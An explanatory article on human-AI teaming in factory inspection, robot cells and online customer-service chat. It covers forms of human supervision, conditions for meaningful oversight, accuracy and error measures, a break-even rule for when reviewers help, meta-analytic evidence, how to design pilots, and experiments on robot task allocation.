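# Human-AI teaming in manufacturing and customer service: how human oversight and direction affect outcomes

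## What people do in a human-AI team and how results are measured

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system or robot share responsibility for one stream of work. In manufacturing, the machine is usually a robot arm, or a camera with software that sorts good parts from bad ones. In customer service, it is a program that writes to customers or drafts messages for a human agent. The people assign the work, check it, correct it and take over when the machine fails. Whether they improve the result depends on what they do and which result is measured.

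For example, in a robot cell at a factory that makes metal housings, a robot arm loads each blank into a machine tool and places the finished housing under a camera, where an AI model marks it as good or defective. An operator looks after the robot. An inspector at the camera station can reverse the model's classification, which is called an override.

The other workplace is a chat desk at an online shop. A real example is Taobao, the main marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. Its customer service had about 38,000 workers in 2024. In May of that year, Alibaba developed an AI agent, a system built on a large language model that conducts a chat and carries out the steps to settle it without a person typing. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the desk works. The agent may handle only standardised problems, which made up less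 than a tenth of chats at the time, and all other chats go to human workers. A designated worker supervises each chat the agent handles and stays responsible for it. If a monitoring algorithm or the worker detects a risk of failure, the worker takes over and finishes the chat. This transfer from the AI to a person is called an escalation.

### Forms of supervision

People have the most direct control when they do the work themselves and the AI only makes suggestions, because nothing happens unless they act. In this suggestion mode, an inspector sees the model's result for a housing on a screen but puts the part in the scrap bin herself, and a chat worker sends, edits or ignores a drafted reply. Taobao's human-staffed desk, the setting of the field experiment in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), suits this form. A chatbot answers first, and customers who still have a problem can move to a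 human agent in the same window. The agent has support tools in a sidebar.

When a person must approve each action, the AI prepares the whole step and carries it out once the person consents. For example, a robot waits for the operator to confirm a new path, or a customer service worker clicks to release a refund that the AI agent has set up. The person can still block any action, but now reviews actions instead of performing them. Rejecting an action usually takes more work than clicking to approve it, because the person has to find an alternative.

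In supervision by exception, the AI acts on its own, and a person steps in only when an algorithm flags a problem or the person notices one, as with Taobao's AI agent. If the supervisor is distracted, the AI's actions go through unchecked. When each action needs approval, distraction delays the work instead.

Auditing happens after the work is done. An auditor might check fifty of yesterday's housings or read a hundred closed chats. This is too late to help a customer who left annoyed, but the auditor can still have the system adjusted or withdrawn. Real workplaces mix these forms. An inspector might approve every rejection but audit only a sample of the parts that the model passed.

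The idea of people supervising automated work predates modern AI. Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015), in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, credit Sheridan and Verplank with proposing supervisory control in 1978, along with a ten-level scale from fully manual work to full automation. Around the middle of the scale, the machine carries out its choice unless a human vetoes it, which is close to supervision by exception. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Oversight therefore involves more than monitoring and intervening, since a supervisor who cannot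 diagnose a problem can do little except stop the machine.

A single scale also hides differences in how far each function of a system is automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation. At the inspection station, the camera and the model may acquire and analyse images with no human help, while the inspector still decides which items to scrap and a mechanical pusher removes them.

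### Meaningful control

A person can hold one of these posts without having control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which starts from the debate over autonomous weapons, cites the case of a person who is "in the loop" but controls very little, because their whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They derive four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective, and which together are sufficient.

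- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button on a factory robot may do, or the right to disregard an output. "Pseudo-options" do not count, such as a stop button that malfunctions or a workplace that ignores the person's corrections by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
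- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and follow through. Exhaustion can defeat this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Slamming the stop button in a split second still counts as self-controlled.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

Sterz and colleagues use "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so the same arrangement may be good enough in one place and too weak in another. They also point out that the first three conditions are the usual conditions of moral responsibility, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions.

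The conditions may also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, as one would expect, but they also felt less knowledgeable. These findings describe how participants felt rather than how they performed, but they give a reason to doubt that supervisors would stay as well informed if a firm took away their options.

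Now try the definition on the robot cell. The gripper has started to scratch the housings on the side that faces away from the operator. She has a working stop button and every intention of doing her job, but she cannot see the scratches, so she has no reason to press it. She has causal power without epistemic access, and her control is not meaningful. Suppose the factory adds a warning lamp. For the faults that the lamp detects, that may well be enough, since she needs only the knowledge that her task requires. For any other fault she is as blind as before, and she cannot tell when the lamp is wrong. (An emergency stop is worth having anyway, as protection against injury.)

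A customer service worker on chat might see that the AI agent has misread a refund request. She can take over with one click, knows the right answer and is wide awake, but her pay drops every time she intervenes. Sterz and colleagues name conflicting interests as a reason why an overseer's intentions may not fit the role, so if the pay rule keeps her from stepping in, her control fails too. She still meets all three conditions of moral responsibility, so it is fair to blame her for the customer's trouble, although her employer wrote the pay rule.

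Actual pay rules can be subtler than this. At Taobao, as Wang and colleagues describe it, workers earned the same for an AI-eligible chat whether the agent or the worker handled it. There was no fee for taking over, but it took time, which reduces what someone on piece rates can earn. Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand if they expect to have trouble justifying the change. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up the same four conditions and adds ideas from work design. It acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but holds that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely. That seems right, but where the pay rule causes the conflict, changing the rule looks like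 a more direct solution.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider everyone who designed, installed and runs the system, as well as the person on shift. They set two necessary conditions. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant facts and human reasons, and would still respond correctly in different circumstances. They illustrate a failure with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results by detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. An inspection model could fail in the same way if most of the defective housings in its training photographs came from a dimly lit night shift. Its results would look excellent until the lighting changed.

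*Tracing* means that one can follow an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system, even if that person was not in control when it failed. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, the scratched housings may trace back to the engineer who placed the operator where she could not see, and the lost refund to the manager who set the pay.

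The two accounts can lead to different judgments of the same workplace. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may be under meaningful control even if it does not always follow its operator's reasons, provided that it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of other people in the chain, such as designers or legislators. Sterz and colleagues would still find a powerless operator ineffective. Their four conditions are more useful for judging whether a particular supervisor can do her job, while tracking and tracing are more useful for deciding who should have arranged things differently.

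### Outcome measures

A supervisor with full control may still make the work slower or worse, so a team also needs to measure speed and quality. On the factory floor, speed usually means throughput, the number of parts that the cell finishes in an hour or a shift. Quality at the inspection station is measured by two error rates. The escape rate is the share of defective parts that the station passes (defect escapes), and the false reject rate is the share of good parts that it throws out. Dividing escapes by all parts shipped would give a far smaller figure, so readers need to know the denominator.

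The injury rate measures safety as the number of injuries per fixed number of hours worked. Serious injuries are rare enough that a single work cell may run for a long time without one, so a short period without any proves little about how safe the cell is.

Speed and quality don't always improve together. In an invented example, a factory adds an AI model to a station where a human inspector had worked alone, and doubles the pace of inspection. One housing in twenty is defective both before and after the change.

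| Per shift | Inspector alone | Inspector with AI, double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Housings inspected | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Defect escapes | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| False rejects | 19 of 950 (2%) | 19 of 1,900 (1%) |
| Correct verdicts | 97.6% | 98.05% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94% | 89.5% |

Throughput has doubled and the share of correct verdicts has risen slightly, but four times as many defective housings leave the factory each shift. Plain accuracy doesn't reflect this because nearly all the housings are good, so a small improvement on the good ones outweighs a serious decline on the bad ones. Balanced accuracy reveals the decline because it averages the share of defective housings correctly rejected and the share of good housings correctly passed.

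A chat desk measures speed by chat duration, the time from the start of a chat to its end, which averaged 462 seconds on Taobao. Duration overstates the labour each chat takes, since workers handled about three chats at once and were active in each for only about 248 seconds. Wang and colleagues use two measures of quality. The retrial rate is the share of customers who come back about the same issue within a set period, seven days in their case, and 43% of chats led to a retrial. The customer rating runs from one to five and averaged 3.57, but customers rated only 17% of chats. The retrial rate doesn't count customers who give up and never come back, and a rating may reflect the tone of a chat as much as its result.

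Among the chats that Taobao's AI agent was eligible to handle, workers who supervised the agent had chats that were 16.8% shorter and ratings that were 0.412 points lower than workers without it. Retrials did not change significantly, which suggests that customers' problems were solved no less often. A firm that tracked only duration and retrials would have missed the drop in ratings.

### Three baselines

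Each of these numbers needs a point of comparison, which can be the human alone, the AI alone or the team. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) names the two comparisons that matter. *Augmentation* means the team does better than the human alone, and *synergy* means it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

They discuss an experiment that shows how far apart the two can be. Participants from the same pool worked through the same interface, with an AI of the same accuracy, on several tasks:

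| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The team achieved synergy on the bird task and augmentation on the hotel review task. On the hotel reviews, people scored 14 points higher with the AI's help than without it, but the AI alone scored 4 points higher than the team. A study that didn't measure the AI alone would have counted both results as successes.

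Many studies don't measure how well the AI performs alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered 1,955 effect sizes from experiments with generative AI, but only 171 came with that measurement. Where it exists, teams on average perform worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever is better.

The Taobao experiment has the same gap. It compared people working alone with people supervising the agent, but it had no group of customers served by an unsupervised agent. Wang and colleagues use the roughly one-third of supervised chats that finished without escalation as a benchmark for the AI without human intervention. This benchmark probably overstates the AI's performance, because it excludes the chats that the algorithm or the worker escalated.

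Augmentation, where the team outperforms the person alone, is sometimes the right standard. Vaccaro and colleagues accept it where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If a robot cell cannot run without an operator, for example, there is no AI-alone result to compare with. Where the AI could do the job by itself, the team has to outperform the AI alone on a measure named in advance. The choice of measure matters because an inspector who checks every verdict may well let fewer defects through than either she or the model would alone, but will almost certainly slow the line.

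## Testing whether a human reviewer improves the result

Suppose the inspection model in the robot cell classifies 95% of housings correctly. If an inspector checks every verdict, she will catch some of the model's errors but also reverse some correct verdicts. Her review raises accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right outputs that she wrongly overturns. The AI gets a fraction 1 − *a* of all items wrong, and she repairs (1 − *a*)*c*. It gets a fraction *a* right, and she spoils *aw*. The team's accuracy is therefore *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*, which beats the AI's own accuracy only if

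(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*.

Out of 1,000 housings, the model gets 950 right and 50 wrong. An inspector who corrects 80% of the errors fixes 40. If she also overturns 5% of the right verdicts, she adds 47.5 errors on average, and accuracy falls to 94.25%. If she overturns only 2%, she adds 19, and accuracy rises to 97.1%. Her review breaks even when *w*, the share of right verdicts she overturns, equals (1 − *a*)*c*/*a*, or 4.2%, where *a* is the model's accuracy and *c* is the share of errors she corrects.

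An inspector who finds four errors in five and leaves 95% of the right verdicts alone sounds like a good inspector. She still does harm, because right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, and the better the model, the more lopsided that ratio becomes:

| AI accuracy | Saved per 1,000 (*c* = 80%) | Spoiled at *w* = 5% | Spoiled at *w* = 2% | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 45 | 18 | 8.9% |
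| 95% | 40 | 47.5 | 19 | 4.2% |
| 99% | 8 | 49.5 | 19.8 | 0.8% |

By the same rule, review helps as long as the AI's accuracy, *a*, is below *c*/(*c* + *w*). This threshold is 94.1% for the inspector with *w* = 5% and 97.6% for the one with *w* = 2%. If a software update raised the model's accuracy from 95% to 99%, even the more careful inspector would start to make the results worse, although her own work had not changed.

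She may work differently with the better model. If she comes to trust it, *w* may fall, but so may *c*. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reviews theoretical work on this problem. Bastani and Cachon (2025) argue that a more reliable AI can make it harder for a firm to give people a reason to stay vigilant. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2026) show that people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are. These results come from models of behaviour, not observations of workers, but they are reason enough not to assume that last year's *c* and *w* still hold.

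An inspector may ignore the model and judge each housing for herself. If her accuracy is *h* whether or not the model was right, then *c* = *h*, *w* = 1 − *h*, and the team's accuracy is *h*, so she improves the result only if she is more accurate than the model. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove more generally that handing any subset of cases to people raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that subset. A person with 90% accuracy would lower the accuracy of a 95% model if she took over every case, but she could help a great deal on the doubtful cases, where the model may be right only 70% of the time.

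Planning tools can leave out reviewer error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which presents a method for deciding which cases go to people, assumes that reviewers are always right, so *c* is 100% and *w* is zero. This deliberate simplification isolates the effect of the other choices. But it also means that more review can never lower accuracy in the model, so a factory shouldn't use the model to decide whether to have a reviewer at all.

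### Unequal errors and the reviewer's time

Accuracy gives equal weight to shipping a defective housing and scrapping a good one. Suppose the model's 50 errors are 10 escapes (defective housings passed) and 40 false rejects (good housings rejected), and the inspector again has *c* = 80% and *w* = 5%. She stops 8 of the escapes and rescues 32 of the good housings. But she also rejects 45.5 of the 910 good housings the model correctly passed, and passes 2 of the 40 defective ones it correctly rejected. Escapes fall from 10 to 4, and false rejects rise from 40 to 53.5.

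Although the reviewer lowered accuracy, she may still have been worthwhile, depending on how serious each error is and how much time her reviews take. Yu and colleagues use an illustrative scale that assigns a loss of 100 units to a missed danger, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. On that scale, six fewer escapes save 600 units and the extra false rejects lose 40.5, a gain of 559.5. Reviewing 1,000 housings uses 1,000 units of her time, so the factory loses 440.5 overall.

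Sending her fewer housings solves the problem. Suppose the 200 passes the model is least confident about contain 8 of the 10 escapes. If she checks only those, she catches 6.4 escapes on average, spoils 9.6 good housings and spends 200 units of time. The factory now gains about 411 units.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for the single case. Let *q* be the probability that the AI's output is right, *L* the loss from an error, *k* the cost of a review and *r* the probability that an error remains after the review, whether the reviewer overlooked it or introduced it. Accepting the output costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average and reviewing it costs *k* + *rL*, so review is cheaper only if

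*q* < 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*.

With the same costs and *r* = 5%, the inspector should review a "good" verdict whenever the model's chance of being right is below 94%, because an error there lets a defective part through. She should review a "defective" verdict only when that chance is below about 62%. For a perfect reviewer the thresholds would be 99% and 67%, so a reviewer who makes more mistakes should get fewer cases. If an error costs less than a review, no case is worth sending to her.

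The rule works only if *q* is reliable. Predictions made with 94% confidence should be right about 94% of the time, and a firm has to check this against known answers before using the rule. More elaborate estimates of risk may not be worth the effort. Yu and colleagues built one from six kinds of signal for a model that predicts dangerously warm days in a salmon river. It ranked the model's errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but the plain rule cost less, at 0.416 units a day against 0.567. When they repeated the comparison across 12 prediction models, each approach did better on six.

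### What experiments have found

The values of *c* and *w* depend on people, so no formula can supply them. The broadest evidence on how people perform comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. The researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and included only those that reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments, because some papers reported several with different groups of participants. These experiments produced 370 effect sizes, because many tested several conditions or measured several outcomes.

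The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The human-AI teams did better than people working alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that such gains are more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

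The average combines two opposite results. In 249 of the comparisons, the AI alone outperformed the human alone, and the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. In the other 121, the human alone outperformed the AI, and the team did better than both by 0.46, or by 0.39 when this group is fitted separately. The bird and hotel review tasks from the previous section show the same pattern. Per 100 items, people corrected 17 more answers than they made wrong in the bird task, but made four more answers wrong than they corrected in the hotel review task.

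Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. That fits the break-even rule, since someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one will have a low *c* and a high *w*. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a good reason to measure people's solo accuracy before appointing them as reviewers. It would also mean that reviewers are less likely to help where firms tend to want AI most, which is on tasks where it outperforms their staff.

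Human review can still improve results. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team outperformed both of its members in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%). Compared with their better member, teams also did significantly better at creating something than at choosing between options. The average effect size was 0.19 for creation and −0.27 for decisions, though the creation figure is based on only 34 effect sizes, and the true gain could be zero. Inspection is a decision task, while drafting a reply to a customer is closer to creation. But a team won't always beat its better member at creation tasks. In one of the experiments, people who edited AI summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI alone and 5.8 for people who wrote their own.

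How work is assigned to the person may matter as much. Hemmer and colleagues (2023), whose experiment is among the 106, trained a model to classify images and to estimate how well a human would do on each one. The model classified the images where its estimated performance was better than the human's and passed the rest to a person. Together they reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues found an association between dividing the work and synergy in *AutoAnalysis*, their 2026 successor on generative AI, but they call these comparisons exploratory and ask for controlled experiments.

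The successor study suggests that the shortfall has not gone away as AI improved, although in the older data the average against the better member rose from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023. The successor study's average, from 54 experiments, is −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without the outliers. The exact figure deserves some caution because AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and humans checked only a small part of their work.

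### What short laboratory tasks can tell a workplace

Critics reasonably object to these findings because participants had little time to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded what participants had been given to learn from. The typical experiment had one session and no practice, and the median number of trials was 30. Only ten papers included outcome feedback, in which participants learn the correct answer after deciding.

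Feedback seemed to matter most in combination with explanations of the AI's output. The estimates below are again measured against the better member:

| Condition | Effect sizes | Hedges' *g* (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations with outcome feedback | 24 | 0.3 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Plausibly, explanations make an AI more convincing whether or not it is right, and only feedback teaches people which explanations to believe. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues warn that the result is correlational. No experiment in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways too. The interval for the favourable condition also includes zero. The result is a good reason to try feedback,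 but it doesn't prove that feedback will make a failing team succeed.

In the supplement to the August 2026 version, Berger and colleagues report that all 370 effect sizes come from artificial laboratory or online settings where people did one task at a time, conditions far from those of a shift at work. Only two of the effect sizes come from experiments in which the AI carried out its choice unless the person vetoed it. The evidence is therefore mainly about suggestion mode, with hardly any on supervision by exception.

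Thirty trials are also too few to include many rare events. If one housing in twenty is defective, thirty housings contain one or two defects. A participant would see the model fail about once, if at all, whereas an inspector who handles 1,000 housings a shift sees it fail dozens of times. The inspector has far more chance to learn the model's weaknesses, but also more time to grow bored and stop looking. A short experiment misses both effects, and reasoning alone can't show which is stronger.

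The laboratory results are still useful to a plant or contact centre. They are a fair guide to what to expect in a new reviewer's first hour, and they show that adding a competent person to a competent machine does not necessarily help. The firm will have to measure the size of the effect on an experienced team in its own workplace.

### Recent studies that measured all three

Some newer studies show why the averages can't replace that measurement. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions in teams with AI systems. The humans were by far the weaker partner, getting slightly more than a third right alone. Picking the best AI in the team for each question would have given about three quarters, but together the humans and AIs reached 81.7%. People rarely relied on an answer of their own, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses. Choosing between two candidate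 answers is perhaps easier than judging whether a single one is wrong.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studies a setting closer to a workplace. The AI was right 85% of the time, and no worker was as accurate alone. Every worker improved with the AI's recommendations, and some became more accurate than the AI. When their reliance on the AI was visible, the number who outperformed it fell by a quarter. A manager who watches reviewers to see how often they follow the AI may therefore change how often they do.

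Whether a human reviewer improves the result can also depend on the measure. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) had experts check an AI's scoring of sleep recordings. The experts working with the AI typically did no better than the AI alone at scoring individual events, but when they checked its work as a quality-control step, they often beat it on the counts that matter to doctors. Individual experts took up between 10% and 78% of the AI's guidance.

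Public evidence from live operations is scarcer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* notes that firms rarely release audit data with verified answers. Qi and Wang cite one encouraging case from demand planning, where Brau and colleagues (2024) found that a well-designed process for combining people and machine learning substantially outperformed both the software alone and the usual practice of letting planners adjust its forecasts.

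### Running a pilot

Staff can misjudge whether AI helps them, so a firm shouldn't rely only on asking them. Qi and Wang recount a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced software developers believed AI tools had saved them time when they had actually taken 19% longer. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro suspects that many organisations overestimate how well their current systems work.

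Before anyone sees a result, the factory should write down what would count as success, including the cost of each kind of error, the cost of a minute of review and a ceiling for any error it can't tolerate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that a weighted average can always rank one system above another that does better on the critical dimension, so the factory must not accept a result that exceeds the ceiling, however good the average.

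Next, the test needs items with known answers. For housings, the answers might come from a slower, more exact measurement, and for chats, from two experienced workers who judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Some cases will have no clear answer, and labeling them as ambiguous is better than forcing one.

The sample has to contain enough AI errors. If the AI is 95% accurate, 1,000 housings contain about 50 errors, which is only enough to estimate a *c* of 80% to within roughly 11 percentage points either way. At 99% accuracy, the factory needs 5,000 housings for the same precision. It can save time by adding known defects, provided that it converts the results back to the natural defect rate. However, inspectors may be more alert when defects are frequent than they would be on an ordinary shift. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1% requires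 about 2,995 cases without an error. That figure assumes the cases are independent, so it doesn't apply to a batch of housings made with the same worn tool.

The next step is to measure the three baselines. For the first, the factory can run the model on every housing and record its verdicts without acting on them. For the second, one group of inspectors judges the housings without seeing the model's output. For the third, another group sees the output and makes the final decision, at the pace and in the interface planned for daily use. No inspector should judge the same housing twice. Assigning inspectors at random keeps the best ones from all ending up in the same group.

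A chat can't be replayed like this, because the customer reacts to each message. The online shop would have to assign incoming chats at random to a worker, to the AI agent or to both. It should give the agent alone only issues where a mistake is easy to undo, and give those customers a quick way to reach a person. If even that is too risky, the shop can't measure the AI alone, so it can show whether the worker and AI together do better than the worker alone (augmentation), but not whether they do better than either one alone (synergy).

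Both groups need time to learn, and ideally they find out the correct answer soon after each decision. The inspectors can find out within minutes if someone measures the housing right away. The chat workers may have to wait a week to see whether the customer comes back, and Berger and colleagues expect people to learn much less from late or noisy feedback. The later weeks should have separate figures, because an average over the whole pilot combines decisions reviewers made as beginners with those they made after gaining experience.

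In the group that sees the AI's output, the firm should store that output before the reviewer touches it. Together with the known answers this gives *a*, *c* and *w* directly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a list of measures for such a study, of which these matter most here:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Correction rate (*c*) | AI errors the reviewer puts right, divided by all AI errors she saw |
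| Wrongful override rate (*w*) | Right outputs she changes to wrong ones, divided by all right outputs she saw |
| Review rate and time | Share of all items that go to a reviewer, and minutes spent on each |
| Agreement | Share of items on which two reviewers, working separately, decide alike |
| Unresolved cases | Share of items that the reviewer can't settle |

These figures are worth calculating for each reviewer as well as for the group. If two inspectors have the same *c* but one has a *w* of 1% and the other 8%, the group average may be near break-even while one inspector improves the results considerably and the other makes them considerably worse. Training or reassigning the inspector with the higher *w* would then help more than abolishing the review.

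The results may favour the AI alone, the human alone, human review of every case or human review of selected cases. If the factory chooses selected cases, it should set the confidence threshold on one part of the data and test it once on another part that wasn't used to choose it. If the system misses more defective housings in that test than the limit allows, the factory must not raise the limit so that the system passes. The inspector should continue to make the decisions until another version passes a test on new housings.

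## Assigning and correcting robot work on the factory floor

A factory where people and robots work together has to decide who assigns the tasks and who corrects the robot's mistakes. In the cell that makes metal housings, an engineer decided before production began that the robot would load the blanks and the operator would look after the robot. *Designing Symbiotic Human–Robot Collaboration in assembly tasks* (Barravecchia, Bartolomei and colleagues, 2025) calls this static allocation. It is predictable and efficient as long as the work stays the same.

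Two other methods change the assignments during the shift. In reactive allocation, a central program draws up the plan and revises it after an unexpected event, such as a collision or a sudden increase in the operator's workload. In proactive allocation, the operator chooses her next task, and the robot takes a task it can do at the same time. This lets her work at her own pace, though the constant adjustment may reduce efficiency somewhat.

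### Who should assign the tasks

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment on how much of this choice to leave to people, with 24 participants from around a university campus. Each participant led a team that had to fetch, check and build eight kits of Lego parts. The participant and an assistant, who was really one of the experimenters, could both fetch and build. The third member was a mobile robot that could only fetch and took two minutes per kit, longer than most people need. Only one team member could use a fetching station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

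Every participant did the job in three rounds, the order of which varied. In the manual round, the participant assigned all 16 tasks (eight fetches and eight builds). In the shared round, participants chose their own tasks and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the remaining round, the robot assigned everything. The robot always decided the order of the tasks, so the rounds differed only in who assigned them.

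The robot planned with a scheduling algorithm called Tercio, which works from the time each member needs for each task. It first looks for the division of work that gives the busiest member as little as possible to do. If *C* is the time that member *m* needs for task *i*, and *A* is 1 when *m* gets that task and 0 otherwise, the aim is to minimise

max over *m* of Σ *C*(*m*, *i*) × *A*(*m*, *i*).

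The algorithm then steps through the shift in simulated time and adds a task to the schedule only if a test shows that the team can still meet its deadlines. In the experiment, it tried 25 ways of dividing the work and kept the best schedule.

Dividing work between a person and a robot is hard to do by intuition, as an invented example shows. One worker and one robot have to complete four kits. The worker takes 60 seconds to fetch a kit and 100 to build one. The robot takes 120 seconds to fetch a kit and can't build.

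| Kits the robot fetches | Robot's work | Worker's work | Busiest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 480 s | 400 s | 480 s |
| 3 | 360 s | 460 s | 460 s |
| 2 | 240 s | 520 s | 520 s |

A worker and a robot can finish sooner if the worker fetches one kit herself instead of leaving all the fetching to the robot. For a team of three with 16 tasks, shared stations and deadlines, a person with pen and paper can check only a tiny fraction of the possible schedules.

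The robot's plans were indeed better. These are the average times in the experiment, with the total added:

| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Participant and robot | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

The robot saved 347 seconds compared with the participant, but 285 of those came from faster planning, and assembly was only 11% shorter. A factory that repeats one plan for months would therefore save much less time than the total suggests, while one that has to replan whenever a delivery is late could save nearly the full amount. The participants were also beginners who planned for the whole team only once, and Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that practice might have made them faster. Practice clearly helped with assembly, where the third round took 66 seconds less than the first on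 average, about the same as the 62 seconds of assembly time that the robot's plans saved.

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned everything, and least willing when they had to do all the assigning themselves. The researchers had expected people to like the shared arrangement best and full control by the robot least. One participant objected, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Others proposed that the robot assign the tasks but a person be able to override it when bored or overwhelmed. A round lasted only about fifteen minutes, and people who are glad to skip a tedious planning exercise may feel differently about giving up planning permanently.

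Participants who chose their own tasks also took on 11 to 12% more work than the robot would have given them, the same mistake as the worker in the example above who fetches two kits and finishes last. But in a second experiment, where a human colleague replaced the robot and worked at its pace, participants who chose only their own tasks took on about 11% less work than the algorithm would have given them. They may have trusted the colleague to do a fair share, or they may not have known how to make good use of a robot.

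### Losing track of the team

A worker who no longer plans may also stop following what the others are doing and lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Situation awareness is part of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, one of their four conditions for effective oversight.

In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) used the same Lego task to measure participants' awareness of their team's work. About 200 seconds in, the experimenter stopped the task and asked the participant what each team member was doing, had done and would do next. The last question was who would finish the remaining tasks if the robot dropped out. The score was the number of wrong tasks named plus the number of right tasks left out, so answering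 kit D when the assistant was building kit A counted as two mistakes.

Participants knew less about their team's actions when the robot had more control over the schedule. However, the paper's three experiments had only 17 to 20 participants each, and this one split its participants among three arrangements, so each arrangement had at most about seven people. Everyone had three minutes to study the finished schedule, but those who had assigned the tasks themselves had already spent time thinking about them. Some of the difference may therefore come from how long participants spent thinking about the plan rather than from their control over it. If so, a factory could partly make up for workers' reduced awareness by showing them the robot's schedule earlier.

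Poor awareness does little harm while everything works. Gombolay and colleagues recount a 1999 study by Endsley and Kaber in which more automation improved performance until the automation failed, and then people did much worse. They see the greatest danger where the robot is not yet reliable, as in new manufacturing applications. A factory with a new robot therefore has reason to accept a slower plan at first if workers help make it. Once the robot rarely fails, there is more reason to let the algorithm assign the tasks, as long as the screen shows each team member's current and next task.

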